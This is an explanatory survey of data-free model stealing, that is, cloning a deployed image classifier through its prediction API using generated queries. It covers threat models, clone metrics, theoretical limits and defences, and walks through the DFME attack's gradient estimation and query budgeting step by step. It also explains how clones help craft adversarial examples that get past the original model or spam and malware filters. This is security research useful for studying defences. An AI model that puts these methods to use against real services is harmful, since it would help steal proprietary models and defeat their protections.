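# Data-free model stealing: cloning a deployed classifier with synthetic queries

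## Model stealing and the attacker who has no data

In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and observing its outputs, without being able to see inside it. In the data-free version, the attacker also has no real data resembling the owner's training data, so they must create the inputs, usually with another model that generates images. The deployed model is the victim, also called the "target" or "teacher", and the copy is the clone, also called the "substitute", "student", "surrogate" or "thief".

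Most work on data-free attacks concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture, represented as a grid of numbers, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logits $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities $p_i = e^{v_i}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$ that add up to one. A service can return all the probabilities (a soft label) or only the most likely class (a hard label). For a photograph of a cat, the soft label might be cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05, and the hard label would be "cat". The soft label carries more information because it also shows that dog received a higher probability than fox.

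### What a prediction service gives away

Companies sell access to classifiers through an API, which lets a customer's program send an input and receive an answer. The provider usually hides the architecture and weights and charges per query, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML and found that all four returned high-precision probabilities along with the label. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 cents per thousand queries.

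Each query gives the attacker an input paired with the victim's output, and enough of these pairs make a training set. The attacker picks a network of a suitable kind as the clone and trains it to match the victim's outputs on the same inputs, typically by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_k V_k(x)\log S_k(x)$, where $V_k(x)$ and $S_k(x)$ are the probabilities that victim and clone give to class $k$. The attacker thus gets labels from the victim, whose owner may have had to pay experts for theirs. The number of inputs the attacker can send is the query budget. The input $x$ need not be a sensible picture, and data-free attacks depend on this.

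The most obvious motive for stealing a model is to stop paying for queries. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a customer who can extract a model for less than the query fees would have cost undermines the provider's business. A thief can also sell the clone, and avoids the costs of developing a model, which *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) says include collecting images, expert annotation and tuning.

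A clone can also be used to attack the victim. An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often invisible to a person, that makes a classifier give the wrong class. Efficient methods of finding the alteration need the classifier's gradients, the rates at which its outputs change as each pixel changes. An outsider cannot compute the victim's gradients but can compute the clone's. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built adversarial examples on a clone and sent them to the victim, which misclassified most of them. They attribute this to the two models having similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible inputs where the predicted class changes. An attacker can use a clone of a spam or malware filter in the same way to get past the original. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation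 Model Era*, add that a stolen model can help an attacker recover the original's training data.

Earlier attacks chose their queries in other ways. Tramèr and colleagues stole logistic regression models, which have one weight per input feature, by solving equations. The returned probability $p$ satisfies $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + \beta$, which is linear in the $d+1$ unknown parameters, so $d+1$ random inputs are enough with high probability. Papernot and colleagues attacked deep networks using only hard labels. They started from a few real samples, for instance ten images of each digit, then repeatedly shifted each sample in the direction in which the clone's output changed fastest and asked the victim to label the results. Orekondy and colleagues queried with public photographs of almost any subject. With 60,000 of them, their clones reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of the victim's accuracy.

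### Queries from the wrong pictures

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how much the query images need to resemble the victim's training data, intended to justify using no data at all. The experiment uses four public datasets that are common in the field. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. SVHN has about 73,000 training images of house-number digits from Google's street photographs, in colour and 32 pixels square. Most of them show several digits, and the correct label is the central one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, also in colour and 32 pixels square, in ten classes: planes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes.

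Truong and colleagues trained one victim on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, then tried to clone each with queries from several sources, using at most 50,000 distinct images. One source was MNIST, whose digits they rescaled and converted from one grey channel to three identical channels to match the victims' input format. As a control, they sent random noise.

| Source of the queries | Accuracy of the clone, CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | Accuracy of the clone, SVHN victim (96.2%) |
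|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tried |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10.0% accuracy, so the clone learned nothing about CIFAR-10 from noise, though it learned most of what there was to learn about house numbers. Truong and colleagues explain the good result with CIFAR-100 by noting that both CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection, TinyImages. They also blended each CIFAR-10 image with an SVHN or MNIST image in varying proportions, and accuracy fell as the share of the SVHN or MNIST image grew.

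They conclude that the success of this kind of stealing depends largely on how complex the victim's task is, and that for complex tasks the queries have to resemble the original data. Two ten-class problems are weak evidence for a general claim about complexity, but there is independent evidence on the mechanism. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) gave 1,000 images of uniform noise to each of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks classified nearly all of them as birds or frogs, so a clone trained on these answers would learn to give those two labels. Micaelli and Storkey infer that these networks have few decision boundaries among noise images and many near real pictures. On MNIST, by contrast, a simple student network reached 90% accuracy by matching a teacher on noise alone. Papernot and colleagues had earlier reported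 that their clones could not learn from Gaussian noise, but they had only hard labels, which may partly explain the difference.

Truong and colleagues also suggest that stealing a model like the CIFAR-10 one with a good surrogate dataset may cost nearly as much as training from scratch. That is harder to accept given the results of Orekondy and colleagues, who drew their queries from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. One of their victims recognised 200 species of bird, and only about 1% of those species appear among ImageNet's classes, yet the clone reached 68.0% accuracy against the victim's 76.5%. Even for a classifier of diabetic eye disease, which had no overlap with ImageNet, the clone scored 47.7% against 58.1%. Unlike in the experiment with SVHN and MNIST, the clones started from networks already trained on ImageNet, and ImageNet is far more varied than a dataset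 of digits. Variety in the queries may therefore matter as much as their resemblance to the victim's training data.

The case for data-free attacks is strongest where public photographs are a poor substitute for the training data. Micaelli and Storkey argue that data kept private by its owners also tends to be hard for outsiders to imitate, and give medical images as an example. However, *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that generator-based attacks need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Orekondy and colleagues quote a price of one to two dollars per thousand queries for commercial image recognition, so every million queries would cost one to two thousand dollars.

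### Generators, and distillation without data

If noise is useless against an object classifier and the attacker can't get suitable photographs, they need a way to generate informative images. Two kinds of image generator are relevant.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator is trained to make the discriminator err. When training goes well, the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. Often it doesn't, because training can be unstable or the generator can produce only a few distinct outputs, a failure known as mode collapse. The space of possible codes is called the latent space, and nearby codes usually give similar images.

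A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step so that it can subtract it. To make a new image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, and each pass leaves a slightly cleaner picture. Many of these models also take a text description to guide the process, and many work in a compressed latent space to save computation. The large ones have learned from enormous numbers of captioned images from the web. Training one during an attack would be far too expensive, so an attacker uses an already trained model and chooses what to generate with it.

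Both kinds of generator normally need real images to learn from. The way round this came from knowledge distillation, a technique for compressing models. In distillation a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher, so that the student can run on a phone, say. Ordinarily the engineer has the teacher's training data at hand. Where privacy or ownership rules that out, data-free distillation trains a generator against the pair of networks:

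$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,L\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\,\big]$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $G(z)$ is the generated image, $T$ and $S$ are the teacher and the student, and $L$ measures how far their outputs differ. Training alternates between updating the generator for a step or so to produce images on which the two networks disagree, and updating the student for several steps to match the teacher's outputs on such images. The teacher and student together replace the discriminator, and the procedure neither uses real images nor pushes the generator towards realism. *Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (2021) contrasts the realistic samples of ordinary GAN training with the "abnormal examples" this method produces, and Micaelli and Storkey saw their generator move from coarse textures to fine patterns that mean little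 to a human viewer.

It still works well. Micaelli and Storkey trained a small student network without any data, and it reached 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its teacher reached 94.7%, and the same small network trained on the full dataset reached 91.0%. On SVHN, the data-free student reached 94.1%, within two points of a student distilled with all 73,000 images.

These engineers owned the teacher, however, and a thief does not own the victim. Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, measure disagreement as the average absolute difference between the two networks' outputs over the $n$ classes. To improve the generator, one has to know how that disagreement changes with each pixel of the image:

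$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(T_i(x)-S_i(x)\big)\,\big(\nabla_x T_i(x)-\nabla_x S_i(x)\big)$$

An attacker who receives soft labels can work out the signs, and can compute $\nabla_x S_i$ because the clone runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker cannot compute $\nabla_x T_i$, which requires passing a signal backwards through the victim's weights. This affects only the generator's training, since the victim's answers do not depend on the clone's weights and updating the clone therefore does not require that gradient. Fang and colleagues call the teacher's gradient "indispensable at the beginning", when the student is still random and offers no guidance about which images would be instructive. One remedy is zeroth-order gradient estimation, which estimates the gradient from the victim's answers to slightly altered copies of the same image. Truong and colleagues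 use it in their attack, DFME, but it uses up queries.

The attacker loses more than the gradient. An engineer can also query the teacher without limit or charge, and can read its logits and inner-layer activations. Micaelli and Storkey used those activations as an extra training signal, and accuracy dropped by about two points on average without it.

### How little the attacker knows

Papers on data-free model stealing share a basic threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and see. The attacker may send any input in the accepted format, up to the query budget, and receives a soft or a hard label. The attacker cannot see the weights, the architecture or the training data. Papers differ so much on what else "data-free" permits that their results are hard to compare.

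In the strictest reading, the attacker knows nothing about what the classes mean. The attacker still knows what size of image the service accepts and, with soft labels, the number of classes, because each answer has one entry per class. Not knowing what the classes mean is separate from having no data. For example, Orekondy and colleagues assumed an attacker who did not know what the victim's classes stood for but had over a million photographs.

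Many papers assume that the attacker knows the names of the classes. This is a mild assumption, since customers have little reason to buy predictions they cannot interpret, and Tramèr and colleagues note that services supply the information needed to interpret them. The names are very useful to an attacker who has a text-to-image model, because each name can go straight into a prompt, but they are of little use to one who trains a generator from noise.

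A less restrictive setting also gives the attacker one real image per class. One image is not enough to train a classifier, but it shows what the class name doesn't, such as whether the victim's "crane" is a bird or a machine, whether the pictures are close-ups or street scenes, and what the lighting and background look like. The attacker can also generate variations of it.

Some attackers use a generator already trained on a vast number of web images, though they may hold no images themselves. If the victim model classifies dogs and lorries, the generator was almost certainly trained on photographs much like the victim's own training data, but if the victim classifies an unusual kind of medical scan, the generator's training set may have included very few such scans. An attack can therefore be called "data-free" because the attacker holds no images, even if it relies on a large amount of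 real data.

An attacker's prior knowledge affects how much of a clone's performance should count as stolen. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) finds that the more an attacker already knows, the less extra queries help. Someone with class names and a text-to-image model could generate pictures of each class, label them with the prompts that produced them, and train a classifier without querying the victim. A fair measure of theft would subtract that classifier's accuracy from the clone's. An attacker who starts from noise has no such knowledge, so the clone learns everything it can do from the victim.

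### Measuring a clone

The usual measure is clone accuracy, the share of the victim's real test set that the clone classifies correctly. Victims differ in quality, so papers often divide clone accuracy by the victim's own accuracy to get a normalised accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 clone that learned from CIFAR-100 pictures, this is 93.5/95.5, or 0.98. Normalising does not correct for chance, so a clone that guesses at random on a ten-class problem still scores about 0.10.

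Agreement, also known as fidelity, is the share of real test inputs on which the clone and the victim predict the same class, whether or not it is correct. Two clones with equal accuracy can differ widely in agreement. Suppose the victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and two clones each classify 80 correctly. Clone A's 80 are all among the victim's 90, and it makes the same mistakes as the victim on the 10 images the victim gets wrong. Clone B is correct on 70 of the victim's 90 and on all 10 images the victim gets wrong. Clone A therefore agrees with the victim on 90 images, and clone B on 70.

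| | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 80% | 0.89 | 90% |
| Clone B | 80% | 0.89 | 70% |

A is more useful to someone planning a further attack on the victim, because it reproduces the victim's weaknesses, but a thief who just wants a free classifier has no reason to prefer it. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) likewise measure theft by accuracy and reconnaissance by fidelity. They also show that a clone trained on the victim's answers cannot reach perfect agreement, because even two identical training runs produce different networks, owing to chance variation in training that extends to the graphics processor's arithmetic. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which an attacker with all the training data and settings reached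 only 93.4% agreement. The ceiling will vary with the task, but a clone with agreement in the low nineties may be close to it.

The term "extraction accuracy" can mislead readers comparing papers because its meaning varies. Tramèr and colleagues use it for agreement with the victim, while Truong and colleagues use it for accuracy on the true labels, even though their formal goal is to minimise disagreement with the victim.

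The direct measure of how useful a clone is for making adversarial examples is the transfer success rate, the share of examples built on the clone that also fool the victim. Papernot and colleagues reported a rate of 84.24% against a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. Clone accuracy may be a poor predictor of this rate. Micaelli and Storkey altered real test images step by step until the student's prediction crossed into another class, and recorded the probability that student and teacher gave to the new class at each step. The average gap between the two probabilities was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10 for their data-free student, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a student distilled from real images. The data-free student matched the teacher far more closely near the class boundaries, where its training images had tended to lie and where adversarial examples are made. However,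 its generator was trained using the teacher's gradients, so a clone stolen through an API may not match its victim as closely.

Defenders who try to detect synthetic queries measure the false positive rate, the share of legitimate queries that a detector wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

All the measures of the clone require real test images, which the researcher has but the data-free attacker does not. The attacker therefore cannot check the clone against real cases, or use such checks to choose settings and decide how long to train. To address this problem, Micaelli and Storkey tuned their method on CIFAR-10 and then ran it on SVHN with the same settings. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets do not include tuning, and that accuracy can be sensitive to it.

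## Theory: what answers on invented inputs can teach

An attacker wants a clone that agrees with the victim on real inputs but, without real data, can only train it to agree on synthetic ones. Theory sets some limits on how far that agreement carries over to real inputs, and on how many of the victim's answers the attacker needs. Most of the theorems concern models far simpler than an image classifier, so their conditions matter as much as their results.

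### From synthetic inputs to real ones

Let $P$ be the distribution of real inputs, $Q$ the distribution of the attacker's queries, and $D$ the set of inputs to which clone and victim assign different classes. The attacker wants $P(D)$, the disagreement rate on real inputs, to be small, but can only observe $Q(D)$. These rates cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs:

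$$|P(D)-Q(D)| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The proof takes one line because $D$ is one of the sets $A$. If the distance is 0.10 and the clone disagrees with the victim on 3% of synthetic inputs, it disagrees on at most 13% of real ones.

The distance is 1, its maximum, when the distributions do not overlap at all, and the bound then allows any disagreement rate from 0 to 100%. Attacks that train a generator from scratch start near this maximum because, as *DiMEx* (2026) notes, a generator with random weights produces pure noise. A detector of synthetic queries gives a lower bound on the distance, because the two distributions can be compared on the set of inputs it flags. The distance is at least the share of synthetic queries the detector catches minus its false positive rate. If it catches 95% of synthetic queries and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, the distance is at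 least 0.94, and the bound would let the clone with 3% disagreement on synthetic inputs disagree on 97% of real ones.

More realistic synthetic images need not reduce the total variation distance. A generator that turns 100 numbers into an image can reach at most a 100-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-sized images, and a real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. Total variation ignores how close the photograph is to that surface. The Wasserstein distance takes closeness into account, because it is the least average distance one would have to move the synthetic images to turn their distribution into the real one. If both models are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a constant $L$ per unit of change in the input, then the average difference between their outputs can be larger on real inputs than on synthetic ones by at most $2L$ times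 the Wasserstein distance. This bound is useful only if $L$ is small, and the existence of adversarial examples suggests that $L$ is large for ordinary networks.

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that the bounds don't rule out, in which the clone and victim agree on the synthetic images but differ on real test images. The query distribution also changes during an attack because the generator keeps learning. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) suggests that this change makes the clone's accuracy rise and fall during training, so an attacker with no real test images may stop when accuracy is low.

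### Why clones can generalise anyway

Clones often work on real inputs, so something other than overlap must be helping. Random noise overlaps about as little with photographs of house numbers as with the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Yet when Truong and colleagues used noise as queries, it worked fairly well against the house-number classifier and not at all against the CIFAR-10 classifier. The total variation bound guarantees almost nothing in either case, so it cannot explain the difference.

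The bound has to hold for every possible pair of models, including a victim that follows one rule on noise and an unrelated rule on photographs. Real victims are more regular, and logistic regression is the extreme case. Because the attacker knows the form of the model, they can solve for its weights, and the clone then matches the victim everywhere, however little the queries overlap with real data.

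Something similar may happen with deep networks when the task is simple or the clone's architecture resembles the victim's, since similar networks may generalise to new inputs in similar ways. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and many experiments are set up in ways that favour it. In their main tests, for example, Pei and colleagues cloned a ResNet-34 with a ResNet-18, a shallower network of the same family.

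A separate line of research tries to recover the weights themselves. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats the network as a kind of cipher and the weights as its key, so stealing the model resembles a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker picks the messages to encrypt. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, when the attacker does not know the architecture. Recovering the exact function eliminates the distribution gap, which remains in data-free attacks with a generator because they only approximate the function.

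### How many bits an answer carries

A hard label over ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten thousand queries therefore yield at most about 33,000 bits. The attacker needs $\log_2 M$ bits to single out one of $M$ equally likely candidate models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses the same calculation for an auditor who starts with 1,000 candidates, or 9.97 bits of uncertainty. After the auditor's queries remove 5.64 bits, about 20 candidates remain.

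An arbitrary setting of ten million 32-bit weights contains 320 million bits, so recovering it from a ten-class classifier would take at least about 96 million hard labels. A useful clone may need fewer, because many settings of the weights give the same classifications and training never produces most of the possible settings. The thief also cares only about real inputs, which are a tiny part of the input space.

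An answer carries the full 3.32 bits only if all ten classes were equally likely as far as the attacker knew. The CIFAR-10 networks that Micaelli and Storkey tested called nearly all noise images birds or frogs, so an answer on noise carried about one bit at most. Answers also carry less information as the clone improves. If the clone predicts the victim's answer with 90% confidence, and the other nine classes share the remaining 10% equally, the answer carries only 0.79 bits on average. This is a good reason to query where the clone is undecided, as Pei and colleagues designed their QEDG attack to do.

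Soft labels can carry much more information than hard labels. Ten probabilities that add up to one contain nine free numbers, or up to 288 bits at 32 bits each, though much of that may be predictable or useless to the clone.

The count also leaves out computation. *Efficient Active Auditing* studies queries that compare a model's behaviour across groups of people, and proves that finding a small set of such queries that identifies the model is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case, so an attacker may be unable to get the information they need in practice, even if it is available in principle.

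### Stealing as active learning

In active learning, a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled instead of accepting a random sample. Suppose a victim labels every number below some threshold negative and every number above it positive. A learner with randomly drawn examples needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. A learner who chooses the inputs needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, because each query can halve the interval that contains the threshold. For an error of 0.001, that is about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand.

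Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) observe in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that model stealing matches query synthesis, the version of active learning in which the learner may invent inputs that would never occur naturally. If such a learner reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ using $q(\varepsilon,\delta)$ queries, a thief who runs the same algorithm against a prediction service has the same guarantee with the same number of queries. Any improved algorithm for query synthesis can therefore also be used to steal models.

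They demonstrated this on halfspaces, classifiers that divide the input space with a single flat boundary. For a halfspace with 64 input features, their attack recovered the boundary's direction to within $10^{-4}$ using 900 queries that returned only hard labels. At Amazon's price, those queries would have cost nine cents. Specifying an arbitrary direction in 64 dimensions that precisely takes about 840 bits, and each two-class answer supplies at most one bit, so the attack came close to the theoretical minimum of about 840 queries.

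Two conditions make this hard to transfer to image classifiers. First, the learner has to know a family of functions that contains the victim and has an efficient learning algorithm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give query counts for halfspaces and decision trees but none for deep networks. Second, the error measure must be defined without real data, for example as the angle between two boundaries or the disagreement rate over all possible bit strings. A small angle between halfspaces means they agree almost everywhere. For an image classifier, a low error averaged over all possible pixel grids would mostly describe its behaviour on noise, so the distribution gap would remain.

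In later work, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) analyse the queries needed to reconstruct decision trees and forests faithfully, and warn that models are easier to steal when the service explains its predictions. More generally, *OML* (2024) proves that no protection is perfect against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. It also derives a cap on the number of answers an owner can safely release, proportional to $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the model. The cap assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, so it describes theft with real inputs better than theft with invented ones.

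### When some answers are wrong

A provider might try to spoil the attacker's training set by returning some wrong labels. Pei and colleagues prove a theorem about this case. Suppose that a learner needs $q$ queries when every answer is correct, and that the service gives a wrong answer with probability at most $\varphi$, below one half, on every input. "Wrong" here means different from the victim's own undisturbed prediction. The attacker can then reach the same error with probability at least $1-2\delta$ using

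$$Q = \frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. With $\varphi = 0.1$, $q = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the first factor is $8/0.64 = 12.5$ and the logarithm is 13.8. Each input therefore needs about 173 queries, for a total of about 1.7 million. At $\varphi = 0.4$, the total is 27.6 million, but a service that gave 40% wrong answers would have few customers.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already given the same formula, including the constants, and both proofs work the same way. The attacker sends each input $R$ times and keeps the most frequent answer. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how often an average of independent trials strays far from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-R(1-2\varphi)^2/8}$. Setting $R = \frac{8}{(1-2\varphi)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$ makes this bound $\delta/q$ per input, so the chance of a wrong majority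 on any of the $q$ inputs is at most $\delta$.

The proof therefore requires fresh randomness each time the attacker repeats a query, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If the service stores its answers, or computes the noise from the input itself, it returns the same wrong label 173 times and the majority vote is wrong too. The attacker could send slightly altered copies instead. Pei and colleagues found that flipping or rotating an image rarely changed the victim's label when clone and victim already agreed on it. But near a decision boundary, where their attack tries to place its queries, an alteration is more likely to change the true answer as well.

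Even with fresh noise, the formula gives only a loose upper bound. In the example above, it still gives about 110 repetitions as $\varphi$ approaches zero, when one would be enough. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked their 64-feature halfspace while the service flipped 40% of its labels, and needed 36,546 queries with an algorithm designed for noise. By the formula, majority voting would take about two million, starting from the 900 noise-free queries and with $\delta = 0.01$. For image classifiers, the larger uncertainty is $q$, for which the theorem gives no value. The theorem also measures error over the whole input space, so it does not address the gap between synthetic and real images.

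The theorem no longer applies if a provider concentrates its wrong answers on certain inputs, so that $\varphi$ exceeds one half there. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence of this kind for halfspaces, in which the provider answers each query using a slightly different, randomly drawn boundary. It defeated the efficient query-synthesis algorithms, but a cruder attack still worked. That attack sent random inputs and averaged them, adding those labelled positive and subtracting those labelled negative, so that the noise cancelled and the average pointed in the direction of the true weights.

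### Can a defence that only watches queries be secure?

Some defences leave the model's answers unchanged and look for suspicious patterns in the queries. In *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction* (2022), Karchmer studied what such "observational" defences can guarantee, and published the work in 2023 as *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. A defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

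If a model is hard to learn from random examples, a complete and sound defence provably secures it, because a client who passes inspection gains little more than random examples would provide. The main result, however, is that under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient observational defence can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness for models that decision trees of polynomial size can compute.

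The assumption concerns Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). A solver sees many random bit strings, each with an extra bit that records whether a secret subset of the string's positions contains an odd number of ones. Some of the extra bits are wrong, and the solver must find the subset. Linear algebra would find it quickly if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe the errors make the problem hard. Karchmer's theorem assumes that no algorithm can solve it even in time somewhat short of exponential.

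The attack behind the theorem comes from Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, who wanted to let a scientist learn from experiments that a rival can watch. The simplest case is a victim $f$ that computes a parity. The learner first obtains answers on random strings $a_1,\dots,a_n$. To ask about a revealing string $v$ without exposing it, the learner picks secret bits $s_i$ and sparse random noise $e$, and sends

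$$v' = v + \sum_i s_i a_i + e \pmod 2$$

If LPN is hard, no efficient observer can tell a batch of such strings from random ones. The learner knows the $s_i$ and the answers $f(a_i)$, so it can subtract $\sum_i s_i f(a_i)$ from $f(v')$. This leaves $f(v)$ plus an error from the noise, which the low noise rate keeps manageable. For decision trees, the individual answers are too noisy to decode, but the learner can combine many of them to find the small groups of input bits whose parity correlates with the victim's output, and build a clone from those. A defence that admits clients with random queries therefore has to admit this learner too. An observer with unlimited computing power could still tell them apart, because the masked queries are not truly random.

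Current data-free attacks on image classifiers do not meet these conditions. The decision-tree result applies to strings of independent, uniformly random bits. Karchmer extends the technique to some other distributions with independent coordinates, but only for functions of a logarithmic number of variables. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and an image classifier uses many of them. The attacks also do no masking, and Pei and colleagues concede that their own synthetic images and those of existing methods "lack any semantic information". A service whose customers send photographs can reject such images without affecting those customers, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a detector to fail against these attacks.

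Covert learning is only worthwhile when random examples are not enough to learn the model. For image classifiers they usually are enough, as Truong and colleagues found when they queried with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who has such images can behave exactly like a customer and needs no cryptography. Monitoring queries can therefore only stop attackers whose inputs look different from those of customers, as a data-free attacker's often do.

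A covert attack on image classifiers would need new algorithms. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) report in *Covert Quantum Learning* that few covert learning algorithms have appeared since 2021. They suggest this may be because such algorithms rely on hardness assumptions and the definition of covertness is strict. Their own versions don't need those assumptions, but their main results are for learning from quantum data.

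## Laboratory experiments in which the service returns probabilities

No theorem predicts how well a clone trained on synthetic images will classify real ones, so researchers measure it by experiment. They train their own classifier, give the attack access only to its outputs, and score the clone on the classifier's real test set. Most attacks from 2020 and 2021 assumed that each output was a full soft label, meaning a probability for every class. DFME, the attack by Truong and colleagues, became a standard baseline for later work and illustrates the whole mechanism.

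### How DFME trains its generator

DFME uses the min-max game of data-free distillation, with the victim $V$ as the teacher and the clone $S$ as the student. In each round, the attacker trains the generator $G$ to increase their disagreement $L$, then trains the clone to reduce it. As the clone improves, the generator has to produce different images to make the two models disagree, whereas the generator in an ordinary GAN imitates a fixed set of real images.

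The generator's update needs the victim's gradient, which the attacker can't compute without the victim's weights but can estimate by changing something slightly, querying again and seeing how far the disagreement moves. Doing this to the generator's weights would take far too many queries, because there are millions of them. The chain rule offers a cheaper way:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}$$

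Here $\theta_G$ is the generator's weights and $x$ is the image. The attacker can compute $\partial x/\partial\theta_G$ exactly because it involves only the generator. The attacker only has to estimate $\partial L/\partial x$, which has just 3,072 values for a CIFAR-sized image.

DFME estimates it by forward differences. If $f(x)$ is the disagreement on image $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{f(x+\epsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

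where $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\epsilon$ is a small step (0.001 in DFME) and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are random directions of length one. Suppose the disagreement is 1.2000 on the original image and 1.2003 after a step along $u_1$. The slope in that direction is 0.3, so with $m=1$ the estimate is a vector of length $3{,}072\times0.3\approx 922$ along $u_1$. The factor $d$ is there because a random direction picks up only $1/d$ of the gradient on average, so multiplying by $d$ makes the estimate right on average when the step is small.

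Any single estimate is very poor. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically lies about 89 degrees from the true gradient, and using ten directions reduces the typical angle only to about 87 degrees. But a small step along the estimate almost always increases the disagreement, because if the disagreement falls along $u_1$, the slope is negative and the formula reverses the direction.

The service may accept only pixel values within a fixed range, such as $-1$ to $1$, and adding $\epsilon u_i$ to the finished image could push a pixel outside it. The generator's last operation is a hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into that range, so DFME adds $\epsilon u_i$ just before this operation and estimates the gradient there.

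### Where the queries go

DFME uses batches of 256 images and alternates between one generator update ($n_G=1$) and five clone updates ($n_S=5$). With one random direction, the generator update takes 512 queries, one for each image and one for its altered copy. Each clone update takes 256 queries, one for each new image. A full round therefore takes 1,792 queries, and a query budget of 20 million allows about 11,000 rounds.

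The share of queries that trains the clone directly is

$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S+(m+1)\,n_G}$$

This gives $5/7$, or 71%, with one direction and $5/16$, or 31%, with ten. The attacker has to choose between better gradients and more labelled images for the clone. Truong and colleagues recorded how many queries DFME needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of directions. Dividing each total by the number of queries per round gives the number of rounds.

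| Random directions $m$ | Share of queries for the clone | Queries to reach 85% | Rounds to reach 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 10.04 million | 5,600 |
| 3 | 56% | 10.02 million | 4,300 |
| 5 | 45% | 16.33 million | 5,800 |
| 8 | 36% | 13.80 million | 3,900 |
| 10 | 31% | 20.00 million | 4,900 |

Using ten directions instead of one reduced the number of rounds by only about an eighth, while each round took more than twice as many queries. Eight directions did better than five, so small differences in the table probably mean little, but nothing in it suggests that accurate gradients are worth the extra queries. This may be because all images share the generator's weights, so errors in unrelated random directions largely cancel over a batch of 256 and thousands of rounds.

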